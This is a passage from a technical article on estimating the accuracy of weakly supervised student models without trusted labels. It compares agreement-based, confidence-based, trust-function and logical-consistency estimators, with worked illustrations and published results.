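A user might not notice this failure. Baek and colleagues suggest checking whether the agreement rates follow a straight line before trusting the estimates. In the CLIP experiments, the agreement rates followed a straight line for every source of randomness the study used, but two of the three lines had the wrong slope. The check can rule out some bad cases, but passing it doesn't show that the accuracies follow the same line.

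The study doesn't offer a theory of why random heads work. One plausible explanation is that brief training leaves some of each head's weights close to their random starting values, especially the weights on features that barely vary in the ID data. These weights have little effect on familiar inputs, but they may matter on unfamiliar ones, where different heads would then give different answers. Runs that start from the same head share these starting values, so they would make the same mistakes. Longer training seems to matter less if it changes the whole network. In the study's image networks, which were trained from scratch for up to 200 epochs, any of the three sources of randomness produced matching lines.

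Random heads weren't always clearly better. When the study fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights, the average error on CIFAR-10C was 29% with random heads and 34% with different subsets, both high. With GPT2-Medium's weights frozen, different subsets did slightly better than random heads on SNLI. When GPT-2 answered questions by generating text, it had no new output head, so the study randomized the starting values of the small set of weights it trained. In that case, all three sources of randomness gave matching lines.

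These results suggest that students differing only in their seeds may agree too much on hard questions if the seed changes only the order of the weak labels. ALine would then overestimate their accuracy. Saving checkpoints may not help either, because the study also varied the number of training epochs within each set of runs, and this didn't correct the lines for runs that shared a starting head. Randomizing the output head, where there is one, would be better, but the study trained its models on correct labels. Students trained on weak labels could all learn the same systematic mistakes from their supervisor, even if their heads differ.

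Fine-tuning several base models is another way to get varied models. The study combined models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, with up to 7 billion parameters, and found that they all followed the same accuracy line on its language tasks and that their agreement rates followed it closely too. For questions on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, ALine-D's error was 3.6%, compared with 19% and 24% for thresholded confidence. All these models date from before 2024, and according to the study, they may share a line because their pretraining data were similar. Without fine-tuning, checkpoints of another model, OLMo 7B, had only a weak linear relationship.

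The estimates got much worse when the agreement rates were even slightly scattered. For CIFAR-100 images blurred as if seen through glass, a line explained 93% of the variation in agreement, but ALine-D's error was 66%, compared with 25% for thresholded confidence. The study's cutoff for treating ALine as reliable was 95%. Thresholded confidence did better than ALine on most of the datasets below the cutoff, unlike in Baek and colleagues' experiments.

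### Misleading features and wrong labels

Agreement can also mislead when models rely on a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that spurious features can bend the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy into a moon shape. Agreement rates formed a second moon-shaped curve above it, so using agreement to estimate accuracy would have given estimates that were too high. Without spurious features, the two patterns matched almost perfectly.

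Theory also supports the match less strongly than the early experiments did. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) analyzed random-features models, which are simplified neural networks in which only the last layer is trained. Whether disagreement followed a line depended on the kind of disagreement, the regularization and the number of parameters. Even when it did, the line could have a different intercept from the line for error.

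Both problems could affect students, since a supervisor's systematic mistakes may teach them a misleading feature. Wrong training labels can also weaken or reverse the accuracy line itself. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of object was partly predictable from the region. When they added random label noise at a rate of 50% and trained until the networks fitted every label, the networks with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The relationship was positive for networks trained on clean labels, and weaker but still positive for networks that hadn't fitted all the noisy labels, for example because training had stopped early.

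They reason that the features that determine the correct answer can't account for a wrong label, so a network must use irrelevant features to fit it. Relying on those features may do little harm on ID data but cause errors when the features change. In their simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

Sanyal and colleagues' results don't show how well ALine would work in weak-to-strong training, because they didn't measure agreement and a weak supervisor's mistakes are more systematic than random noise. But the results give a reason not to assume that students A and B lie on the same line, since A stopped early, while B trained for longer and reproduced more of the wrong labels. Miller and colleagues found that training time only moves a model along the line, but their models were trained on correct labels, and this may not hold when the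 labels are wrong.

### Weak labels in place of ID accuracy

ALine also requires each model's true ID accuracy. For a student trained on weak labels, the ID data are questions like those the supervisor labeled, and the user may not have correct answers to them. The obvious substitute is how often the student matches the weak labels. The table shows the effect of this substitution if the 100 questions in the illustration are the ID data and the line to some OOD set has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2.

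| Illustration | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| True ID accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| OOD accuracy given by the line | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| Match with the weak labels | 84% | 96% |
| OOD estimate from the weak labels | 72.4% | 88.5% |

Even when the line is exactly right, the estimate is 4 points too high for A and 28 points too high for B, and it ranks the worse student first. Unlabeled OOD data can't correct this in ALine-S because they affect only the slope and intercept. ALine-D needs the same ID accuracies in every equation.

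### From easy questions to hard ones

A more defensible substitute is a set of easier questions that people can grade. The user would score each student on these questions, measure how often pairs of students agree on the easy and the hard questions, and fit a line to the agreement rates. The user would then use this line to estimate each student's accuracy on the hard questions from its accuracy on the easy ones. This assumes that the students' accuracies on easy and hard questions follow the same line as their agreement rates.

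Published tests of ALine mostly involve shifts such as images from a new source or questions about a different kind of text, rather than a shift from easy to hard questions. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor probably makes few mistakes on easy questions and many on hard ones, so a student's tendency to copy its mistakes may not show up until the questions get hard. Suppose students A and B are both 95% accurate on a set of easy questions, and the 100 questions in the illustration are the hard ones. ALine-S must give both students the same estimate, although A's accuracy on the hard questions is 80% and B's is 72%. This resembles Camelyon17, where models with the same ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies.

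ALine-D can give the two students different estimates, but it may rank them in the wrong order. Two seeds of A agree on 95% of the hard questions and two seeds of B on 98%. If each pair agrees on 97% of the easy questions and the slope is 0.8, ALine-D estimates an accuracy of 93% for A and 97% for B. Agreement on the easy questions doesn't show how much of B's agreement on the hard questions comes from copied errors.

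Baek and colleagues tested models trained on data like the labeled set. Students may instead have trained on the hard questions, so there is little reason to expect their agreement to fall on those questions as it does on unfamiliar inputs.

A user can test part of the assumption by dividing the graded questions into easier and harder groups, fitting a line to agreement on the two groups, and checking whether the line correctly predicts each student's accuracy on the harder group. If the prediction fails, the user has good reason not to extend the line to questions that nobody can grade. Even if it succeeds, the line may still fail on questions harder than any in the test, particularly if the supervisor starts to make a new kind of mistake on them.

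## Confidence as an estimate of accuracy

The estimators in the previous sections compare several models, and they often fail when those models are too alike. Estimating accuracy from confidence requires only one model. A classifier gives every possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the answer it chooses. If a student is less confident on new questions than on old ones, it is probably also less accurate on the new ones. Several methods use this drop in confidence to estimate accuracy.

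Researchers designed these methods for classifiers trained on correct labels. A student trained on weak labels learns to predict its supervisor's answers, so high confidence may only mean that the supervisor's answer was easy to predict.

### Three estimators

Let $s(x)$ be a model's confidence on input $x$. The simplest estimate of its accuracy on new data is its average confidence there:

$$\hat a_{\text{AC}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s(x)].$$

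This is correct if the model is calibrated on the new data, but neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Difference of confidences, which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from the model's accuracy $a_{\text{old}}$ on a labeled dataset and assumes that accuracy falls by as much as confidence does:

$$\hat a_{\text{DoC}} = a_{\text{old}} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s(x)].$$

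The model can be overconfident, as long as it is equally overconfident on both datasets.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced average thresholded confidence. It finds a threshold $t$ such that the share of labeled examples below it equals the model's error rate on them, and then counts how many new examples reach the same threshold:

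$$P_{\text{old}}\big(s(x) < t\big) = 1 - a_{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat a_{\text{ATC}} = P_{\text{new}}\big(s(x) \ge t\big).$$

The table gives ten confidence values from each dataset.

| Illustration | Confidence on ten questions (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled questions, 7 answered correctly | 99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 85, 80, 72, 65, 55 | 83% |
| New questions | 98, 94, 91, 83, 81, 71, 70, 66, 60, 52 | 76.6% |

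The model got three labeled questions wrong, so three confidence values must fall below the threshold, and any threshold between 72% and 80% works. Five of the new confidence values fall below it, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. Average confidence gives 76.6% for the new questions, and difference of confidences gives 70 + 76.6 − 83 = 63.6%.

The method assumes that the share of answers below a fixed confidence threshold still matches the error rate when the data change. It doesn't require confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The threshold depends only on how many labeled answers are wrong, so the estimate would be the same if the three mistakes were the three most confident answers.

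### Results and the need for an assumption

Garg and colleagues tested the estimators on image and text classifiers. The table shows the average error of the estimates in percentage points. They applied temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence using labeled data, in every column of results except the first.

| New data | Average confidence, unscaled | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Seed disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
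|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 9.9 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shift | 18.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 33.5 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of object (Nonliving-26) | 41.7 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence did best in every row. Seed disagreement did worst on the Amazon reviews. The classifier there was a fine-tuned language model, so this result fits the later finding that lightly fine-tuned models agree too much. In the last row, the classes were the same as in training, but the new images showed kinds of object absent from the training images. Every method failed there, and even thresholded confidence was off by 18 points.

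The early results for thresholded confidence came from 2022 classifiers. The method did much worse on some of the fine-tuned language models in the 2024 tests of agreement-on-the-line, so those early results don't carry over to all language models.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no estimator can work for every kind of shift. For an arbitrary classifier, labeled old data and unlabeled new data determine the new accuracy only if they also determine how likely each answer is for each new input. The user therefore has to assume something about how the data changed.

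For example, suppose half of the old questions have the answer yes, and 90% of the yes questions and 40% of the no questions are long. A classifier that says yes to every long question is right 75% of the time. In the new data, half of the questions are long. If long and short questions are each as likely to have the answer yes as before, the classifier is now 77% accurate. If instead the share of yes answers has fallen to 20%, and yes and no questions are each as likely to be long as before, it is 66% accurate. The new questions look the same in both cases, so an estimator must give the same estimate for both.

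Garg and colleagues show that, in a simple model with one reliable and one misleading feature, thresholded confidence gives the right accuracy no matter how often the misleading feature is wrong. But it can overestimate accuracy if the new inputs lie closer to the boundary between the classes, which is one way questions might get harder.

Replacing weak labels with true ones is also a shift, and a particularly difficult one because the labels can change while the inputs stay the same. Unlabeled inputs can't be used to detect such a change.

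### Hard labels, soft labels and rewards

A supervisor's labels can be hard, giving only its answer, or soft, also giving its probability for that answer. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their language tasks and hard labels for chess, where the label was the supervisor's preferred move.

Whether the student trains on the supervisor's soft or hard labels affects its confidence even if it doesn't affect its answers. Suppose a supervisor gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. A student that perfectly copies the soft labels is also 70% confident and 70% accurate, so its average confidence correctly estimates its accuracy. A student that perfectly copies the hard labels gives the same answers with almost 100% confidence.

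Soft labels preserve some information about the supervisor's mistakes if the supervisor is calibrated. Burns and colleagues report that their weak labels were typically calibrated, but they had fine-tuned the supervisors on correct labels for the same tasks. A supervisor labeling questions beyond its ability may be much too confident, and soft labels would pass that overconfidence on to the strong model.

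Reinforcement learning can remove the information altogether. Suppose a supervisor says yes to 70% of a group of questions that the student can't tell apart. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the student does best by giving yes a probability of 70%. If it instead earns a point whenever its sampled answer matches the supervisor's, its expected reward for saying yes with probability $p$ is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

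which is highest at $p = 1$. Unless something else in the training holds it back, the student will become certain of an answer that it has good reason to doubt.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

The extra training term that Burns and colleagues used to raise PGR on their language tasks also affects confidence directly. The full loss for yes-or-no questions is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big).$$

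Here $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and a target, $f(x)$ is the student's probability of yes, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. The second target, $\hat f_t(x)$, is the student's own answer, which is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ rises over the first fifth of training from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and from 0 to 0.5 for the others.

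The threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as yes. This assumes the user knows the overall share of yes answers, which was half in these balanced datasets. The adjustment made little difference on most tasks but helped considerably on a few.

Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two terms combine into one with the target

$$(1-\alpha)f_w(x) + \alpha\hat f_t(x).$$

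Suppose a student gives yes a probability of 60% and its rounded answer is yes, but the supervisor gives yes only 10%. Plain training would pull the student toward 10%, and so toward answering no. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the combined target is $0.25 \times 0.1 + 0.75 \times 1 = 77.5\%$, so the student keeps its answer and becomes more confident in it. This improves accuracy when the student was right, but it also preserves the student's mistakes.

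If the supervisor also favors yes, with 70% confidence, the target rises from 70% to 92.5%. The student would have answered yes anyway, so only its confidence changes. The loss can raise confidence on every question, but it affects accuracy only on questions where it changes the answer. The next table applies the same calculation to a student that copies all of the supervisor's answers, with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy.

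| Illustration: what the student trains on | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 70% | 70% |
| Soft labels with the confidence loss, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 85% | 70% |
| Soft labels with the confidence loss, $\alpha = 0.75$ | 92.5% | 70% |
| Hard labels | Almost 100% | 70% |

If students A and B had trained with this loss at $\alpha = 0.75$ and fitted its targets exactly, their average confidence would be 91% and 92%, while their true accuracies are 80% and 72%. A student's average confidence would depend on how often it disagrees with the weak labels, but not on how often it is right when it disagrees.

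Experiments in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* show that the confidence loss can raise or lower accuracy. With GPT-2 supervising a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised accuracy on science questions from 77.9% to 82.2%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 62.2%, which was below the supervisor's 64.9%. The loss rewarded confidence in both cases, so a user could not have told from a rise in confidence whether accuracy had risen or fallen.

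### Calibration of weakly supervised students

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies calibration in weak-to-strong training. It uses expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE, so an ECE of 0.05 means the two are within 5 percentage points of each other.

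Their theorem says that a student's calibration error stays close to its supervisor's if their probabilities are close. For yes-or-no questions, it reads

$$\big|\text{ECE}(\text{student}) - \text{ECE}(\text{supervisor})\big| \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-d}},$$

where $d$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical. The bound is loose, since a divergence of only 0.01 allows a difference of 10 points.

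As stated, the theorem also has a counterexample. Suppose the answer to half of all questions is yes and the supervisor always gives yes a probability of 50%, so it is perfectly calibrated. The student gives yes 51% when the answer is yes and 49% when it is no. It gets every question right with 51% confidence, so its calibration error is 49 points, but the bound allows only 1.4. A tiny change in probabilities can make a model far more accurate and so abruptly change its calibration error. The inequality does hold for a different quantity, the average gap between a model's probability and the true probability for each input. But a student that reproduces its supervisor's probabilities exactly also has the same calibration, and the experiments show students moving in that direction.

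Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, small language models from 2019 and 2023, to pick the more harmless of two responses. Larger students tended to be worse calibrated. As the supervisors became more capable, the students' calibration error first fell and then rose. Longer training on soft labels gave the clearest result, lowering both the students' accuracy and their calibration error toward the supervisor's. The largest GPT-2 student ended up less accurate than its supervisor, which scored 90.95%.

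Average confidence would therefore have become a better estimate of accuracy as the students got worse. Choosing the best-calibrated student would have tended to favor one that had copied its supervisor more. These supervisors were over 90% accurate, with an ECE of 0.04 to 0.05, so their students had good calibration to copy. With hard labels, longer training should instead push confidence toward 100%, because hard labels leave out the supervisor's uncertainty.

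### Thresholds fitted to weak labels

Like ALine, thresholded confidence and difference of confidences need the model's accuracy on labeled data. If a user replaces that accuracy with the rate at which the student matches the weak labels, and the new questions come from the same distribution, the estimate will equal that match rate.

In the illustration, student A disagrees with the weak labels on 16% of questions, so the user sets the threshold so that 16% of A's answers fall below it. On new questions of the same kind, about 16% of answers again fall below the threshold, which gives an estimated accuracy of 84%. For student B, the estimate is 96%. Difference of confidences gives the same two estimates because average confidence doesn't change between the two sets of questions.

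The truth plays no part in this calculation, and more unlabeled questions would only bring the estimate closer to the match rate.

Setting the threshold with trusted labels from easier questions avoids this problem, but it can overestimate accuracy on hard questions. Suppose again that both students get 95% of the easy questions right, so the user sets each student's threshold so that 5% of its answers to the easy questions fall below it. On the hard questions, 27 of B's 28 mistakes are copied errors. If B learned these from hard labels, it may be as confident in them as in its right answers. Most of them would then pass the threshold, and the estimate would stay near 95% even though B's true accuracy was 72%.

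### Temperature scaling

The most common way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a number $T$. For yes-or-no questions, the raw output is the log-odds $z$, and the adjusted probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}.$$

The user chooses the $T$ that makes the probabilities best fit some trusted labels. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence without changing any answers. If student B were 96% confident in everything, a $T$ of about 3.4 would bring its confidence down to its true accuracy of 72%. If A were 84% confident, a $T$ of only about 1.2 would bring it down to 80%, so each student needs its own $T$.

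These values require trusted labels from the real task, and a user who has those labels can measure accuracy directly. If the trusted labels came instead from easy questions on which B was 95% accurate and 96% confident, $T$ would be about 1.1. B's confidence on the hard questions would then be 95%, still 23 points too high.

In Garg and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling made average confidence a much better estimate of accuracy, but the estimate was still off by 13 points on the satellite images. On yes-or-no questions, temperature scaling can't improve the estimate from thresholded confidence, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence and the threshold moves with them. And if B is as confident in a copied error as in its right answers, it will be equally confident in both at any temperature.

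### Predicting which answers are right

A more ambitious fix is to train a separate predictor of correctness, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* does for the strong model's answers. The strong model answers questions with known answers, then learns to predict the probability that it got each one right, called P(IK) for "I know". When P(IK) is above 0.8, the strong model trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on a weak label, which the method adjusts toward the labels of similar questions.

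Training the predictor requires correct answers, but they can come from another dataset. The study trained it on ARC, a set of science exam questions, and tested it on five other datasets. Each score is the chance that a question the model answered correctly gets a higher P(IK) than one it answered wrongly.

| Test questions | Predictor trained on the same dataset | Predictor trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
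| Science (SciQ) | 92% | 89% |
| Reading (BoolQ) | 85% | 79% |
| Everyday situations (CosmosQA) | 88% | 80% |
| Ambiguous pronouns (Winogrande) | 73% | 64% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 69% | 48% |

The study concludes that P(IK) generalizes to some degree across tasks and difficulties. That is fair for the first three datasets, but on math the predictor did slightly worse than chance. The study describes the two lowest-scoring datasets as much harder than the rest, which matters because weak-to-strong training is meant for hard questions. The scores also measure only how well P(IK) separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A predictor could do this well even if its average P(IK) were far from the true accuracy.

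Students trained with this method beat those trained with the confidence loss on all three datasets in the main comparison. Some of the gain came from the correct ARC labels themselves. With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, a version that learned to predict P(IK) but never used it to choose labels achieved between a third and three quarters of the improvement over plain training.

Other methods try to identify the weak labels that are correct. Burns and colleagues tried training only on the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

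Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, replaced the supervisor's confidence with a small neural network that reads the supervisor's activations. They trained the network on a dataset with correct answers to predict whether each of the supervisor's answers was right, then used it to select weak labels on other data. For general-knowledge questions, they trained it on one multiple-choice dataset and used it to score labels on five others, where its ECE was 0.03 and 98% of the labels it selected were correct. Its ECE was 0.11 on one set of math problems and 0.14 on another.

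The comparisons also suggest that little can be learned from a supervisor's own confidence. In one chess experiment, a supervisor that solved only 6.9% of test puzzles taught a much larger student.

| How the study chose the training labels | Student's accuracy on chess puzzles |
|---|---|
| At random | 38.1% |
| Highest probability from the supervisor | 37.5% |
| Highest confidence stated by the supervisor | 33.4% |
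| Highest trust score | 44.1% |
| Correct labels instead of weak ones | 39.9% |

Selecting puzzles by confidence was no better than selecting them at random, and selecting by stated confidence was worse. Student accuracy is an indirect test because selection also changes which puzzles the student sees, and the trust function favored easier ones. But random puzzles of the same difficulty gave a student accuracy of only 35.9%, so difficulty doesn't explain the trust function's advantage.

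The trust function can be used in fewer settings than confidence. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that it performed worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also requires the supervisor's activations, which a human supervisor doesn't have.

They also describe a way to limit the error rate among the selected labels, using some trusted labels from the real task. For confidence $1-\delta$, the method adds a margin of $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the error rate observed among $n$ selected examples. In their example, the target error rate was 10%, and 16% of the weak labels were selected. At 95% confidence, meeting that target would require at least 150 selected examples even if none were wrong, or over 900 trusted labels in total if 16% are selected. The guarantee also holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, but their basic procedure tries many.

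| Repair | Labels it needs |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Trusted labels for questions on which the student is as overconfident as on the real task |
| P(IK) | Correct answers to another dataset, to mark the strong model's answers |
| Trust function | Correct answers to a dataset in the same format, to mark the supervisor's answers |
| Trust function with an error limit | The same, plus trusted labels from the real task |

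Uzunoğlu and colleagues use trust scores to select training data, but a user could also estimate accuracy from them. The average score over all weak labels estimates the supervisor's accuracy. To estimate a student's accuracy on yes-or-no questions, the user would average the trust score where the student agrees with the weak label and one minus the score where it disagrees.

This requires more than overall calibration. Suppose a trust function gives every weak label in the illustration a score of 70%. It is calibrated, since the supervisor is right 70% of the time, but the resulting accuracy estimates are 64% for A and 68% for B, which wrongly ranks B above A. To get A right, the scores would have to average 80% on the questions where A agrees with its supervisor and 19% where it disagrees. A user can compute both averages without trusted labels, but needs trusted labels on the questions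 where A disagrees to know whether the average there is correct.

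## Logical inconsistency as evidence of error

If a student says that a proof is both valid and invalid, one of its answers must be wrong. A user can know this without knowing the correct answer or assuming anything about how the supervisor's mistakes reached the student. Asking the student many logically related questions and counting the contradictions gives a lower bound on its error rate.

The minimum error rate implied by a student's contradictions is often far below its true error rate, because a student can be wrong without contradicting itself. Several studies have instead used consistency to predict accuracy, but this again requires assumptions like those behind the other estimators.

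### What a violation proves

Suppose the correct answers to $k$ linked questions must satisfy some rule, and the student's answers violate it. At least one of the $k$ answers is then wrong. If the user sorts the questions into groups of $k$, and the student violates the rule in a share $V$ of the groups, it makes at least one mistake in each of those groups, so

$$\text{error rate} \ge \frac{V}{k}.$$

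The groups can't share questions, because one wrong answer could then cause violations in several of them.

The simplest groups are negation pairs, such as "Is this proof valid?" and "Is this proof invalid?" A student that gives the same answer to both has got exactly one of them wrong. A student that gives opposite answers has got either both right or both wrong. If $W$ is the share of pairs with both answers wrong, then

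$$\text{error rate} = \frac{V}{2} + W.$$

The user can observe $V$ but not $W$. The table shows what this means for students A and B if they repeat every copied error in both forms of the question.

| Illustration, out of 100 negation pairs | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers wrong (copied errors) | 17 | 27 |
| One answer wrong (violations) | 6 | 2 |
| Minimum error rate | 3% | 1% |
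| True error rate | 20% | 28% |

A user who found violations in 6% of A's pairs would know only that A's error rate was at least 3%. A student that was wrong on both halves of every pair would have no violations. B violates the rule less often than A because it copied more of its supervisor's mistakes, so ranking the students by consistency would put B first even though it is the worse student.

The minimum is also an average over both forms of the question. All the mistakes behind A's six violations could be in the negated versions, which the user may not care about.

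People's answers can also be consistent but wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, five annotators guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. Their answers were perfectly consistent, in that they never called both posts in a pair the one more likely to be his, but they were right only 60% of the time on the test questions.

The guarantee is weaker still for probabilities. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. If a forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to $1 + d$, its average Brier score on the two questions is at least $d^2/4$. A total of 110% therefore guarantees only that the score is at least 0.0025, while answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

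### Checks on chess engines, forecasts and bail decisions

Researchers have used many rules of this kind. These are the most common:

| Check | What correct answers must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change its answer |
| Swapped order | If response 1 is better than response 2, then response 2 isn't better than response 1 |
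| Monotonicity | A team is at least as likely to survive the group stage as to win the tournament |
| Conditional probability | The probability of two events together is that of the first, times that of the second given the first |
| Decomposition | A direct answer matches the one reached through sub-questions |

Some violations give a tight lower bound on the error rate. For example, a judge that always prefers the response it sees first violates the swapped-order rule on every pair, so its error rate must be at least 50%, which is also its true error rate.

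Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied such rules to tasks where people can't easily grade individual answers. They started with Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than people and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights can't change who is winning, but the engine's ratings differed by more than 0.1 for 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then recommended a move that reduced that estimate to zero.

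Giving Leela eight times as much search made these failures between 3 and 6.6 times rarer, so the engine became more consistent as it became stronger. But Fluri and colleagues caution that when two engines have different designs, the more consistent one doesn't necessarily perform better. The same could be true of students trained with different methods.

When the team used a genetic algorithm to search for contradictions, differences above 0.75 were about nine times as common as in random positions. Such a search is useful for finding mistakes, but the resulting violation rate applies only to the positions it selected. To bound a student's error rate on a task, a user would need groups that represent the task.

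In their forecasting experiments, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. They scored violations of logical consistency from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
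| Conditional probability | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. GPT-4 was much more consistent on three of the checks, but it failed the conditional-probability check more than half the time. That check used only 51 sets of questions, so the difference between the two models on it may be due to chance.

The team also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, each with ten altered versions whose criminal records were better or worse. For 78 suspects, or 5%, it denied bail but would have granted it to someone with a worse record. At least one of the 11 decisions in each of these groups must be wrong, which implies an overall error rate of at least 0.45%. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model was mostly consistent because each case had only a few features, so a simple rule was easy to apply,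 but they add that its decisions weren't necessarily correct. A student that has learned a simple but wrong rule from its supervisor could look just as consistent.

### Consistency and forecasting accuracy

Even if violations reveal few errors directly, models with more violations might be less accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Using questions about events after the models' training data ended, they compared each forecaster's consistency on ten checks with its Brier score.

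One of their measures of inconsistency is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event with probability $p$ and its opposite with probability $q$, this is

$$-2\log\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\Big).$$

The measure is zero when $p + q = 1$. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, while forecasts of 89% and 1% give about 0.06, although each pair sums to ten points more or less than 100%. The measure therefore gives more weight to inconsistencies near certainty.

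The next table shows how this measure correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability, two events | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
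| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Probability of either event | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The checks varied widely in how well they predicted accuracy. On the news questions, forecasters that violated the negation rule more often tended to be more accurate. The 0.92 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from the best of ten checks, chosen after the results were known, but both conditional-probability checks did well on both sets of questions.

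A plausible reason is that an uninformative forecaster can pass some of the checks. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks, and the check on how new evidence should change a forecast. By their formulas, it would also pass four others. It would fail only the two conditional-probability checks and the check on the probability that at least one of two events happens. These three checks had the strongest correlations with the Brier score on the news questions, so checks that an uninformative forecaster can't pass may be better guides to accuracy.

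The compared models differed widely in ability, and Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. Students fine-tuned from one base model may differ mainly in how much they copied from their supervisor, and their consistency might not correlate with their accuracy.

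Making a forecaster more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate in their experiments. They adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction. Those contradictions became less severe, but neither the results on other consistency checks nor the Brier score reliably improved. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they prompted GPT-4 to consider the opposite question first. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

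*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a later, more encouraging result. Its method for making forecasts more consistent lowered an existing forecaster's Brier score from 0.152 to about 0.138, with similar results across three training seeds. The score fell by about 9% on the original questions and by 20% on their negated versions. Inconsistency can thus point to mistakes that training can fix, at least when the forecaster already has some information about the answer.

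### Combining constraints with agreement

Contradictions can also improve accuracy estimates based on agreement between models. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, the 2017 paper by Platanios, Poon and colleagues, tested this on NELL's noun-phrase classifiers. The method uses the constraints that some categories exclude each other (a city can't be a bird) and that some contain others (every bird is an animal).

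The method treats the true categories of each phrase and the error rate of each classifier as unknowns between 0 and 1, then finds the values that break a list of soft rules as little as possible. One rule is that if a classifier outputs yes and isn't making an error, the true answer is yes. Another is that if a phrase is a city and a classifier labels it a bird, the classifier is making an error. Agreement between classifiers influences the estimated categories, and contradictions raise the estimated error rates.

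Constraints can also show when all the classifiers have their answers reversed, which the three-classifier equations can't do. With seven mutually exclusive categories, reversing every correct answer would put each bird in the six wrong categories at once.

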